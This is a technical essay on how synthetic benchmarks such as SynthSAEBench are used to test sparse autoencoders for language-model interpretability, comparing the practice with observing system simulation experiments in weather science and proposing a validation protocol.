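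Mueller and colleagues later compared supervised and unsupervised methods on other tasks. In one test, they replaced the part of Gemma 2's activation that should hold the answer to a science question and checked whether the output changed as predicted. Averaged over layers, the prediction was correct 88 percent of the time with directions learned with supervision, 82 percent with the activation's individual numbers, and 70 percent with SAE latents.

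#### Several dictionaries that fit

The supervised dictionary has the same form as an SAE's decoder, so it shares the SAE's assumption about how activations are structured. Its version is stricter, because each vector always appears at the same strength. But the activations come from a real language model, so the assumption can fail, and the editing test would show it.

The test can't establish that the model uses these three attributes and no others. Makelov and colleagues tried a dictionary with a separate vector for each combination of a name and its place in the sentence. It can reproduce the original dictionary exactly if each of the two names includes half of the vector for the order:

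[u(name to predict) + ½u(order)] + [u(repeated name) + ½u(order)] = u(name to predict) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

In practice, the two dictionaries gave nearly the same reconstructions. Another plausible list of attributes, with one for each of the three places where a name occurs, approximated the model poorly. The data can therefore rule out some descriptions without distinguishing between others.

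Makelov and colleagues call imposing the attributes a central limitation. But they argue that the attributes agree with what Wang and colleagues found about the circuit, and that their editing test doesn't require latents to match the supervised vectors one by one. For instance, an SAE could represent each name through several overlapping groups of names and still allow accurate edits. They think their SAEs learned something like this.

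The appeal to the circuit is reasonable, but the circuit doesn't fully explain the model. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside it affect GPT-2's answers more than some inside it. When they replaced the activation of the first-layer MLP, which Wang and colleagues did not study, the answer changed in 99.9 percent of cases. The earlier study may therefore have missed some variables, though this doesn't make the three attributes wrong.

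### The toy network that took a shortcut

A planted truth can turn out to be wrong, as happened in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). To test a tool that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each of 100 inputs. Each function returns x + max(0, x) for its input x, so it doubles positive inputs and leaves others unchanged. Only a few inputs are active at once, so each neuron could in principle help compute several functions.

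The obvious solution uses each of the 50 neurons to compute one function and ignores the other 50 functions. If an active input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, ignoring its function produces an average squared error of 1/6. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is about 0.083. The trained network did better than this, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. The tool found a separate mechanism for each of the 100 functions, and Braun and colleagues counted this as a successful recovery of the "ground truth mechanisms". However, they suspected that the network might not work quite as theory described, and gave its behaviour a different name, "compressed computation".

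Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low error to a side effect of the design. The network represents its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and carries them to the output along a path that bypasses the neurons. The directions overlap slightly, so each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore have to correct this leakage as well as compute max(0, x).

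Bhagat and colleagues rewrote the task to control the leakage. The network did no better than the obvious solution without leakage, and its error fell as leakage increased, up to a point. When they continued training a network without the leakage it had been trained with, the error immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution. The neurons also worked mostly in 50 directions that the leakage determined. They included "probably" in their title because they could not fully explain the network.

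The tool's result is now hard to interpret. The network responds to all 100 inputs about equally, so the 100 mechanisms may still describe its weights accurately. But a tool that found the 50 directions linked to the leakage would have failed the test, even though it would have uncovered something the network's makers missed.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then looked for a network that does what Braun and colleagues had intended. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) They removed the bypass, which also removed the leakage. The network learned half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest when they trained it on the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. By that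 measure, the obvious solution has 28 times the error of the trained network.

This time they studied the mechanism before using the network to test any tool. Each function uses its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. To check that the combination identifies the function, they moved the activations for one input onto the neurons belonging to another. In every case, the network's strongest output switched to the one for the second input. They also rebuilt the network from the list of combinations and three numbers, with an error only 13 percent higher than the original's. They can't fully explain the difference, but they plan to use the network as a ground truth for testing interpretability tools.

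## Checking a synthetic benchmark against real language models

Networks with partly known structure are few and mostly small, so researchers who design SAEs for language models still rely heavily on synthetic activations and on real activations whose true features nobody knows. Weather scientists connect a simulation with reality by withholding the same instrument in both and comparing how much the forecasts deteriorate. The closest counterpart for SAEs is to make the same change in both settings, such as replacing one design with another, and compare the effects:

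effect = score after the change − score before it

A fair comparison needs a score that researchers can compute for both the synthetic benchmark and real language models. That rules out MCC and F1 against true features and leaves reconstruction and the proxy metrics.

### The five patterns in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a looser comparison. They find that SynthSAEBench reproduces five patterns from earlier studies, several of which used SAEBench, the standard collection of proxy metrics. They conclude from this that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to real language models.

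| Pattern in language models | Result on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench but reconstruct poorly | Best MCC and F1, poor explained variance |
| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench | Best explained variance, poor MCC and F1 |
| Supervised probes detect concepts better than SAE latents do | Average F1 of 0.974 for probes, about 0.88 for the best SAE |
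| With more active latents, recall rises and precision falls | The same trade-off |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well | Nearly identical F1 with 20 or 25 active latents |

The researchers knew all five patterns beforehand. They cite earlier work for each, and Chanin himself had reported the Matching Pursuit results in 2025. They don't describe adjusting the generator to produce the patterns, but they included hierarchy and correlation because earlier studies had found both cause problems for SAEs. Reproducing a known result is weaker evidence than predicting an unknown one, as researchers did for Aeolus years before its launch.

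The patterns also match only in direction. Halliwell and colleagues could compare the sizes of the real and simulated effects in the Gulf of Mexico. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give no language-model figures to compare with 0.974 and 0.88, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 0.09 is realistic. For Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit, "good latents" means high proxy scores on language models but a close match with the true features on SynthSAEBench, so the comparison works only if the proxy metrics measure true recovery.

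Simpler generators would probably reproduce most of the patterns too. Overlap between features is enough to produce the precision-recall trade-off. Supervised probes learn from labels that SAEs don't get, so they should outperform SAEs wherever SAEs are imperfect. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also performed about equally, though badly, on the independent features that Korznikov and colleagues used.

The Matryoshka pattern is more informative because it did not appear on those independent features. If it depends on hierarchy, finding it in language models would be some evidence that the models' features are hierarchical too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest similar tests as future work, building generators on different hypotheses about features and seeing which one makes SAEs behave as they do on language models.

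Their existing variants can't serve that purpose, because the patterns for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit held in nearly all of them, including one with no random correlations. This is reassuring for anyone who doesn't know the right settings, but it also means the patterns are no evidence that the benchmark's correlations are realistic.

### Testing the proxy metrics on a known truth

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test the proxy metrics themselves. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs with seven settings each for the number of active latents. He then recreated sparse probing and two other SAEBench metrics, with synthetic features in place of concepts such as professions. The other two work as follows:

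- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents that matter most for detecting one concept, and checks whether this spares the detection of related concepts.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier. For example, if every doctor in its training data is male, it may rely on gender to identify doctors. The metric switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

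SAEBench's other general metrics need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not test them this way.

He added controls of known quality. A "perfect oracle" has the true directions of the 4,096 most common features as its decoder, and its encoder returns their exact strengths. Three degraded SAEs have random weights or shuffled decoder directions. He also ran tasks on the 12,288 rarer features, which he assumed the SAEs had no room to learn. If a metric also rises with SAE quality on these rarer features, it is measuring something other than how well the SAE represents them.

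The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Metric | Tracked features | Untracked features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 16 latents, single features | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing with 16 latents, combinations of features | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents switched off | −0.03 | 0.42 |
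| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.65 | Features too rare to test |
| SCR, 500 latents switched off | −0.64 | Features too rare to test |

Sparse probing followed true recovery reasonably well, but it can't separate good SAEs from very good ones. Probes using 16 latents detected single tracked features with over 99 percent accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

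At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is a serious failure because the oracle perfectly represents all the features used in the SCR tasks. Without a known truth, SCR would have looked acceptable at this setting, and a researcher would have taken those 11 scores as signs of excellent SAEs.

Chanin also trained five new SAEs on each of three variants of the generator. The rank correlation between SCR and MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, 0.30 when features were half as common, and −0.10 when they were one and a half times as common. Chanin considers this range too wide to be sampling noise. That seems overconfident, since two unrelated rankings of only five items have a 1 in 24 chance of a correlation of at least 0.9. On the same variants, the correlation for sparse probing on single tracked features ranged from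 0.00 to 1.00, and Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between MCC and the number of active latents. The oracle's low score is stronger evidence against SCR than these correlations are.

The variants also affected a negative control, the correlation between MCC and sparse probing on single untracked features, which should be low. It was 0.13 when features were half as common and 0.73 when they were one and a half times as common. Chanin attributes this to common untracked features becoming detectable through latents for other features that tend to appear with them. So the evidence that sparse probing ignores untracked features also depends on the generator.

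#### Failures that also appear on a real model

Chanin followed four SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B through training. With 500 latents switched off, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, even though reconstruction improved throughout. With 10 switched off, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. The same metric therefore gives suspect results on both synthetic and real activations. This is closer to the weather scientists' comparison than the five patterns are. The oracle test has no equivalent on Gemma, because building an oracle requires the true features.

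Degraded controls, however, work without a known truth. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE for Gemma, which made the directions meaningless but left the encoder intact. The sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. A metric that asks a language model to describe each latent and then predict when it will be active stayed at 0.790. Neither metric uses the decoder, so sparse probing's agreement with MCC, which scores decoder directions, must come from the way training ties the encoder and decoder together. A new design that loosens this tie could get a good probing score with poor directions.

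Korznikov and colleagues tried three subtler controls on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained the rest, and the second did the same with the decoder's directions. The third let the decoder's directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. These baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The scores were 0.87 and 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the latents, and 0.73 and 0.72 for edits to the model's knowledge.

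The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas chance similarities in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are only about 0.02. These decoders may have learned a good deal about the true features. Even so, the small gaps mean that a high score on these metrics is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

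Validating a metric on SynthSAEBench also relies on the benchmark's assumption that each feature has one direction. An SAE that splits the time-of-day circle into eight latents would do very well on a probing task such as "is it between midnight and 3 a.m.?", although none of its latents represents the cycle. SynthSAEBench contains no circles, so the audit can't test whether sparse probing scores track true recovery when features have other shapes.

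### Matching the generator to measured activations

Weather scientists tune simulated observations until their measurable statistics match those of real ones. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) use this approach to study why so many SAE latents are "dead", meaning that they never become active on any input. With the same SAE settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

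They traced the problem to the average activation, μ. Before training, each latent has random weights w, and its response to an activation x has two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. If μ is large, it swamps the second part, so a latent whose weights point away from μ always gets a negative value and never becomes active. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this problem by

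γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviations of the activation's entries. For a TopK SAE with n latents, of which k can be active at once, they derive an approximate formula for the share that are dead before training:

share dead ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. C is about 4.26 if researchers check 100,000 inputs, because the largest of that many random fluctuations is typically about 4.26 standard deviations.

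With the researchers' usual settings of 8,192 latents and 64 active at once, t is 2.42. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, so the formula gives Φ(2.42 − 0.28), or 98 percent of latents dead, which matches the observed share. For a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, with a γ of about 8, the formula gives 97 percent, but the observed share was 83 percent. The researchers attribute such overestimates to real activations that are sometimes more extreme than a bell curve allows and occasionally activate a latent that should be dead according to the formula.

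Simon and colleagues checked the cause by generating activations from 100 sparse features in 50 dimensions and adding a constant offset to one dimension. When they changed only this offset, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was exactly 1. Across 454 combinations of real models and layers, it was 0.89 for TopK SAEs and 0.82 for latents that were dead because their values were always negative.

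They also subtracted the average activation from both the synthetic data and ESM3's activations. On synthetic data with a γ of 40, this nearly eliminated dead latents and raised the average similarity between true features and their closest latents from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, dead latents before training fell from 83 percent to near zero, and the number of biological concepts (out of 187) that at least one latent detected well after training rose from 73 to 127.

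The real models also had a cause of dead latents that the generator lacked. On Evo1, a model of DNA, 73 percent of latents were still dead before training even without the offset. Of the 4,096 independent directions in which its activations can vary, 4 held 99 percent of the variance, so latents pointing in other directions responded too weakly to activate. Rescaling all directions to have equal variance solved the problem. Comparisons with real models should produce corrections like this. This one was possible because researchers can count dead latents on a real model, even though they cannot count correctly recovered features.

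#### What SynthSAEBench matches

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso based some of their generator's statistics on real models. The average length of an activation is 28, with a standard deviation of 5, as in one layer of the small language model Pythia-160m. Their estimate of feature overlap comes from a different model, Gemma 2 2B.

Nobody knows how many features Gemma has, but the estimate of overlap isn't very sensitive to the number. For N random directions in D dimensions, the similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour is roughly proportional to √(ln N / D). Going from 1 billion to 100 billion features raises this similarity by only 11 percent. The estimate does depend on features being spread out roughly evenly, but training might place related features close together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations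 or the hierarchy, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns".

A benchmark can resemble one model but not another, as the statistic γ shows. A rough calculation from SynthSAEBench's settings gives a γ of about 0.2, because the constant offset has a length of only 0.5 and even the most common feature is absent 60 percent of the time. GPT-2 also has a γ below 1, so the benchmark resembles it in this respect. But a designer who tested only on SynthSAEBench would not learn that a large offset could leave most of an SAE's latents dead on AlphaFold3.

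#### Letting the network react to synthetic activations

Researchers can also feed a synthetic activation to a network and compare its effect with that of a real one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) did this with the smallest version of GPT-2 in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. When researchers gradually move an activation in an early layer towards another real activation, the final layer's activation changes little at first and then abruptly. The abrupt change usually comes later if they move the early activation towards a random point instead.

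Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic targets from the latents of an existing SAE. One method picked latents at random. Another replaced each active latent with one that is active about equally often. The most elaborate method also copied the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others. For each kind of target, they ran 1,000 trials and recorded where the jump occurred. The table shows how much the distribution of these positions differed from that for real targets, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

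| Target | Difference with steps of fixed length | Difference with steps scaled to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for similarity too | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Much of the most elaborate method's apparent realism came from the shorter distance to its targets. With steps of a fixed size, it looks by far the most realistic, but its targets were closer to the starting activations than those matched only for frequency, and a shorter distance makes the jump happen earlier. When the researchers divided every path into the same number of steps, even random latents did slightly better.

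The synthetic activations also failed a different test. Real activations sit on a "plateau", where small disturbances hardly affect the final layer. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed synthetic activations towards random points, they found much less pronounced plateaus. Activations from the most elaborate method were about as easy to disturb as random points. As with the identical twin in the Gulf of Mexico, being realistic on one measure did not make them realistic on another.

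The study covers one layer of one small model, with prompts of only 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its synthetic activations are built from SAE latents, so the difference could come from the latents or from how the researchers combined them. They found that the SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference, but they did not try to reproduce which latents tend to be active together.

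### No instrument for features

Forecasters get new measurements of temperature and wind every day, independent of any model. Interpretability researchers can collect as many activations as they like, but no instrument measures features. Comparing synthetic activations with real ones therefore can't test whether a benchmark's features have the same form as real features, though it can test the benchmark's other properties.

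*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) shows why this matters. A language model's last step, the readout, turns an activation into a score for each possible next token, and it amplifies some directions far more than others. Researchers can train an SAE on activations before or after this scaling. Both versions contain the same information, since anyone who knows the scaling can undo it.

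Xiao and Wilson generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with two features present at a time and the strongest amplification 100 times the weakest. Whether SAEs did better with scaled or unscaled data depended only on whether they created the sparse features before or after the scaling. When they created the features before the scaling, SAEs trained on unscaled data had an average similarity of 0.84 to the true features, compared with 0.50 for SAEs trained on scaled data. When they created the features after the scaling, the average was 0.84 with scaled data and 0.48 with unscaled data.

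On three real language models, Xiao and Wilson could measure only reconstruction, the detection of labelled concepts, and the effects of steering the model with latents. Each method reconstructed best by its own error measure. SAEs trained on unscaled data did better in all 18 settings when errors were measured without the scaling, and SAEs trained on scaled data did better in 17 of 18 when errors were measured in the output scores. Neither result shows where real features are sparse. Xiao and Wilson also found a statistic of the data that predicts which method will do better, but they tested it only within the same family of generators.

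Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over forecasters because they can intervene on the real system they study. Anyone with a language model's weights can change an activation, rerun the model and repeat the experiment thousands of times, whereas forecasters can't add a storm to the real atmosphere to see how the rest of the weather responds. If an SAE's description of the model is right, it should predict the effects of such changes. These tests still need controls, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs did as well as fully trained ones at editing.

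Real tests are also much faster than in weather science. Aeolus launched 12 years after the 2006 simulation of its benefits. Training one of Chanin's synthetic SAEs took 20 to 30 minutes on one processor, and training an SAE for Gemma on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours. SAE researchers can therefore check a synthetic benchmark's predictions far more often than a space agency can check those of an OSSE.

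### A proposed protocol

The following protocol for synthetic interpretability benchmarks is based on Hoffman and Atlas's five requirements for OSSEs. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. **A realistic truth.** Researchers choose a particular model and layer and match the generator to its measurable statistics. These should include the length of the activations, γ, how many directions hold most of the variance, and how common extreme values are. A single layer is the right unit because, with identical SAE settings, the share of dead latents in ESM3 ranged from over 80 percent in early layers to under 20 percent in later ones. Researchers keep some statistics out of the tuning so that they can use them as a test.
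2. **A realistic difference between the truth and the tool.** Researchers list the assumptions that the generator shares with each SAE design, then build further generators that break them one at a time. For SynthSAEBench, one would have no hierarchy and another would replace some directions with circles. If the ranking changes, they report which assumption it depends on.
3. **The tool as people use it.** Researchers train the SAEs with the same procedure as for a language model and choose the settings without looking at the truth. Korznikov and colleagues matched the number of active latents to their data, but nobody knows the right number for a language model.
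4. **Realistic imperfections.** Researchers add noise, which SynthSAEBench lacks, and try several sizes, since they can't measure the right one directly. Some of it should be correlated across dimensions or depend on which features are present, because independent noise is a poor substitute for structured error.
5. **A check of the whole system.** Researchers train the same set of SAE designs on synthetic and real activations, apply the same proxy metrics to both, and compare the sizes of the effects as well as the rankings. They first drop any metric that ranks an oracle below trained SAEs or can't detect the kind of damage that matters for the comparison. They also publish a prediction for at least one new design before training it on the real model.

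Suppose that replacing one design with another raises the sparse probing score by 0.06 on synthetic activations and by 0.04 on real ones. The benchmark gets the direction right but overstates the gain by half. As with the satellite and the float, multiplying the next design's synthetic gain by two-thirds is a sound correction only if both design changes depend on the shared assumptions to about the same extent.

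Noise in the proxy metrics limits the fifth step. Chanin estimates from repeated evaluations of one SAE that two SAEs must differ by at least 0.012 on sparse probing with five latents for a single evaluation of each to separate them. For SCR with 500 latents switched off, the figure is 0.086. When he compared four similar Matryoshka designs, he could reliably tell them apart on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. At present, researchers can therefore check a benchmark's predictions about large differences between designs, but not about most of the small improvements that new SAE papers report.

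## What success and failure on a simulated truth allow one to infer

Some researchers accept that a shared model makes a test too favourable but still run such tests, because they expect a bad result to be informative. They reason that a tool that fails when its assumptions are true will also fail on the real system, where those assumptions hold only approximately.

In a 2007 email discussion recorded by NOAA, Takemasa Miyoshi, who develops data assimilation methods, agreed that identical-twin experiments are too optimistic, but wrote that if a method fails in one, "there would be no chance that we succeed in the real case". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument for SynthSAEBench, which they call a "lower-bound test" because its data fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly. They write that designs that fail even on such data "have little hope on real LLMs". A lower bound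 on the task's difficulty is an upper bound on scores, so the argument implies that no design does better on a language model than on the benchmark.

### The 2007 dispute over identical twins

The presentation under discussion compared two assimilation methods, 3D-Var and LETKF, in an identical-twin experiment. 3D-Var normally uses a fixed table of background errors, while LETKF re-estimates them from a group of forecasts. LETKF did much better, and when researchers used it to choose where to observe, 2 percent of the data gave 90 percent of the benefit.

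Some participants thought that nothing followed from such results. According to the minutes, a specialist named Emmitt had said earlier that the field had already agreed identical twins were invalid. Tom Schlatter saw no reason to spend time on them, since no forecast model will ever be perfect. But another participant, recorded only as Zoltan, pointed out that nobody had shown them to be invalid, and Miyoshi agreed that anyone who called them invalid had to prove it. Erik Andersson, however, wrote that researchers who choose the simplified experiment have to show that it is valid for their purpose.

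Others took positions in between. Ad Stoffelen found the usual case against identical-twin experiments "rather dogmatic", although he agreed that they can't measure an instrument's absolute value. Michiko Masutani was willing to use them as a reference, but thought it dangerous to base recommendations about instruments on them. Jeff Whitaker doubted that they could be used to rank methods, because much of the difference between 3D-Var and more advanced methods disappears when model error is large.

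They also disagreed about the direction of the bias. The minutes record a general agreement that the background in an identical twin may be too close to the truth, which leaves observations too little to correct. Stoffelen expected this too, but noted that people often avoided identical twins for the opposite reason, that they exaggerate the value of new instruments. Miyoshi rejected the general view. In his experience, ensemble methods underestimate the background error even in an identical twin, and researchers can tune them to correct this. Nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment that settled the question. The later Gulf of Mexico study found both kinds of bias. Its identical twin overestimated the value of satellite data and underestimated the value of salinity profiles.

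Miyoshi also suggested using simulations to test the scores themselves, by comparing each score with the true error. Chanin's audit of SAE metrics later did much the same for interpretability.

### Why a failure can be more informative than a pass

Miyoshi could consistently distrust good results from identical twins and still learn from bad ones. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 tools, of which 300 would work on the real system. The test is easy, so 95 percent of the working tools pass, but so do 60 percent of the others. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

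| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that work on the real system | 285 | 15 |
| Tools that don't | 420 | 280 |
| Share that work | 40% | 5% |

Before the test, a tool has a 30 percent chance of working. A failure lowers this to 5 percent, but a pass raises it only to 40 percent because so many bad tools also pass.

The low probability that a failed tool works depends on the assumption that working tools rarely fail. If only 70 percent of working tools passed, 90 of them would fail along with the same 280 tools that don't work, and a failed tool would still have a 24 percent chance of working. Researchers who abandoned every failed tool would discard 30 percent of the working ones.

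The value of a pass depends mainly on what share of bad tools pass. If only 10 percent did, a pass would raise the chance that a tool is good from 30 to 80 percent. Researchers can roughly estimate this share by testing tools they have deliberately made worse, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their partly random SAEs for real language models. On Gemma 2 2B, they also tightened the limit on how far decoder directions could move from their random starting points.

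| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Similarity to random start at least 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Similarity to random start at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

With the limit at 0.95, a decoder direction can have a similarity of at most 0.31 to any direction perpendicular to its starting point. The probing and editing scores still fell only a little, so many of the SAEs under this limit would also meet a pass mark that most trained SAEs could reach.

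The scores still carry some information. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times and compared fully trained SAEs with the baselines across two models and several layers. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper's summary that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although the differences are often small.

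Scores also come in degrees, so someone has to choose the pass mark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stress that no SAE design achieves perfect recovery on SynthSAEBench. If perfection were the pass mark, every design would fail, including any that work well enough to be useful, so a failure would leave the chance at 30 percent. The best design's F1 score of 0.88 might be too low for a safety monitor that must catch every instance of a feature, but good enough for a researcher looking for hypotheses to test.

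For a failure to count heavily against a tool, three things have to be true:

1. The tool's assumptions hold in the simulation.
2. The real task is at least as hard in every respect that affects the tool.
3. The failure does not come from something peculiar to the simulation, such as the training settings.

### Whether the tool's assumptions hold in the simulation

An identical twin gives the assimilation method a correct forecast model, but the method also makes assumptions about the size of the errors. In the earlier example of a badly tuned gain, assimilation raises the error variance in the identical twin from 0.1 to 0.275. The same gain halves the error variance of the less accurate real forecasts that researchers tuned the method for.

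The method works in reality but fails in the supposedly easier test. Something similar may explain why 3D-Var's analysis error stayed too large, as Masutani noted in the 2007 presentation. Ronald Errico described the difficulty in the same discussion. Researchers who retune the background errors for the identical twin change both the model and the error table, so they no longer know which one caused a difference in the results.

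SynthSAEBench satisfies the assumption that features are directions that add up, but its recommended SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. A design might fail because it has too few latents and do well with more.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the mismatch is deliberate, because they believe SAEs for language models always have it too. They want designs that recover features cleanly despite it, so they see imperfect recovery as a problem for researchers to solve rather than a flaw in the test.

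That is a good reason to include narrow SAEs, but it conflicts with their description of the benchmark as a "best-case scenario" for SAEs. The claim about language models is also uncertain. They cite a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues for it but acknowledge that the number of features in a language model is unknown. If a layer of Gemma had 50,000 features, the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on it, with 73,728 latents, would have had more latents than features. Testing each design at several widths, including one latent per feature, would show how much of the failure comes from narrowness.

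People often suggest that SAEs do poorly on language models because features are not really single directions. SAEs struggle even when features are single directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in the designs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis". Their results support the claim about designs and training, but the hypothesis could also be wrong. An SAE that mixes up features that are single directions could do even worse on curved ones.

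### Whether the real task is at least as hard

Language models are probably harder for SAEs than the benchmark in some ways. For example, they may contain circular features or structure that nobody has thought to simulate. But the argument requires that language models not be easier than the benchmark in any way that matters, and they may be easier in at least two.

#### How much the features overlap

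In SynthSAEBench, the similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages 0.15, about what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for Gemma 2 2B. According to their appendix, even trillions of features would overlap substantially less in a modern language model, because large models have many more dimensions. With 6,000 dimensions and 10 trillion random features, the average would be below 0.1. Overlap makes features harder to tell apart, so a design that fails on the benchmark could do better on a larger model.

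Even for Gemma, matching the closest neighbours reproduces only part of the problem. A latent's false alarms depend largely on its typical similarity to whichever features are present. For random directions, this similarity is about 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions, or 0.036 in the benchmark's 768 dimensions and 0.021 in Gemma's 2,304. In the earlier calculation for the benchmark, it produced a random error of about 0.9 and false alarms in about 0.4 percent of samples. With Gemma's dimensions and everything else unchanged, the random error would be about 0.5, and false alarms would occur in about two samples per million.

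The advantage would disappear if Gemma had about 100 features present at once instead of 34, since the random error would again be 0.9. Nobody knows the actual number, so it is unclear which task is harder in this respect.

#### Where the features point

The generator starts with random directions and reduces their overlap regardless of which features appear together. A trained network might instead put features that often occur together at right angles and let only those that rarely do overlap. Features would then interfere with one another less than they do with random directions, which would make an SAE's task easier. Training could also make the task harder by giving related concepts, such as two breeds of dog, similar directions.

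Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that in spaces of this size, even the best possible arrangement would hardly reduce the overlap between closest neighbours. That is a good answer to concerns about the average amount of overlap, but it doesn't address which features overlap. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not model more complex geometry.

### Failures that do not carry over

Korznikov and colleagues tested some of the same SAE designs as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on a different simulated truth, which provides a direct test of the lower-bound argument. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. When all features were equally common, every design except TopK failed almost completely. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a similarity above 0.8, although its explained variance was about 0.67. Korznikov and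 colleagues write that since three designs fail in this simplified check, a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty".

Their next experiment counts against this. They made the feature frequencies more realistic, so that the most common features appeared in about 6 percent of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK got worse, as expected, and recovered 43 percent of the features, but the three designs that had recovered almost nothing now recovered 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, so it did not reflect TopK's much higher recovery.

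The contrast with SynthSAEBench is larger. That benchmark adds correlations and a hierarchy, both of which make an SAE's task harder. If the lower-bound argument were generally reliable, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka should have failed there too. But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, Matryoshka had the best F1 score, 0.88, and the other two recovered features reasonably well. The inference from a simple test to a more realistic one is therefore wrong in this case. Researchers can rarely check that inference, but they can here because both truths are known completely.

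A likely reason is that the simpler data are more crowded. If k other features of equal strength are present in D dimensions, the random error from overlap is about √(k/D) times the strength of a feature:

- For Korznikov and colleagues' data, √(19/100) ≈ 0.44.
- For SynthSAEBench, √(33/768) ≈ 0.21.

Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and activates at half the feature's usual strength. It would give a false alarm in about 13 percent of samples in Korznikov and colleagues' data and less than 1 percent in Gemma. Gemma would be as crowded as that data only if about 440 features were present at once.

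They chose 32 features per dimension because real SAEs often have 32 or more latents per dimension, while earlier toy experiments typically used about two. But at the same ratio, random directions overlap less with their closest neighbours in a larger space. With 73,728 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this overlap is only about a quarter of what it is with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions.

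Korznikov and colleagues report that their results on SynthSAEBench confirm their findings, since only TopK had a high average similarity to the true features. But the scores depended heavily on the number of active latents. When they allowed 100 instead of 20, TopK's score rose from 0.64 to 0.83 and BatchTopK's from 0.32 to 0.49, even though the data contain only 34 features at a time on average. Testing only the lower setting would have led them to underrate both designs.

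#### Separating the design from its training

TopK's near-perfect result shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the features, so the other designs can't have failed for lack of it. Supervised probes provide the same check on SynthSAEBench. Without such a check, a design might have failed because the task was impossible.

This still leaves open whether the fault lies in the design or its training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Training can also make a large difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka's scores dropped when few latents could be active, apparently because many latents almost never became active. Changing the training procedure reduced the problem, so they don't consider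 it fundamental to the design.

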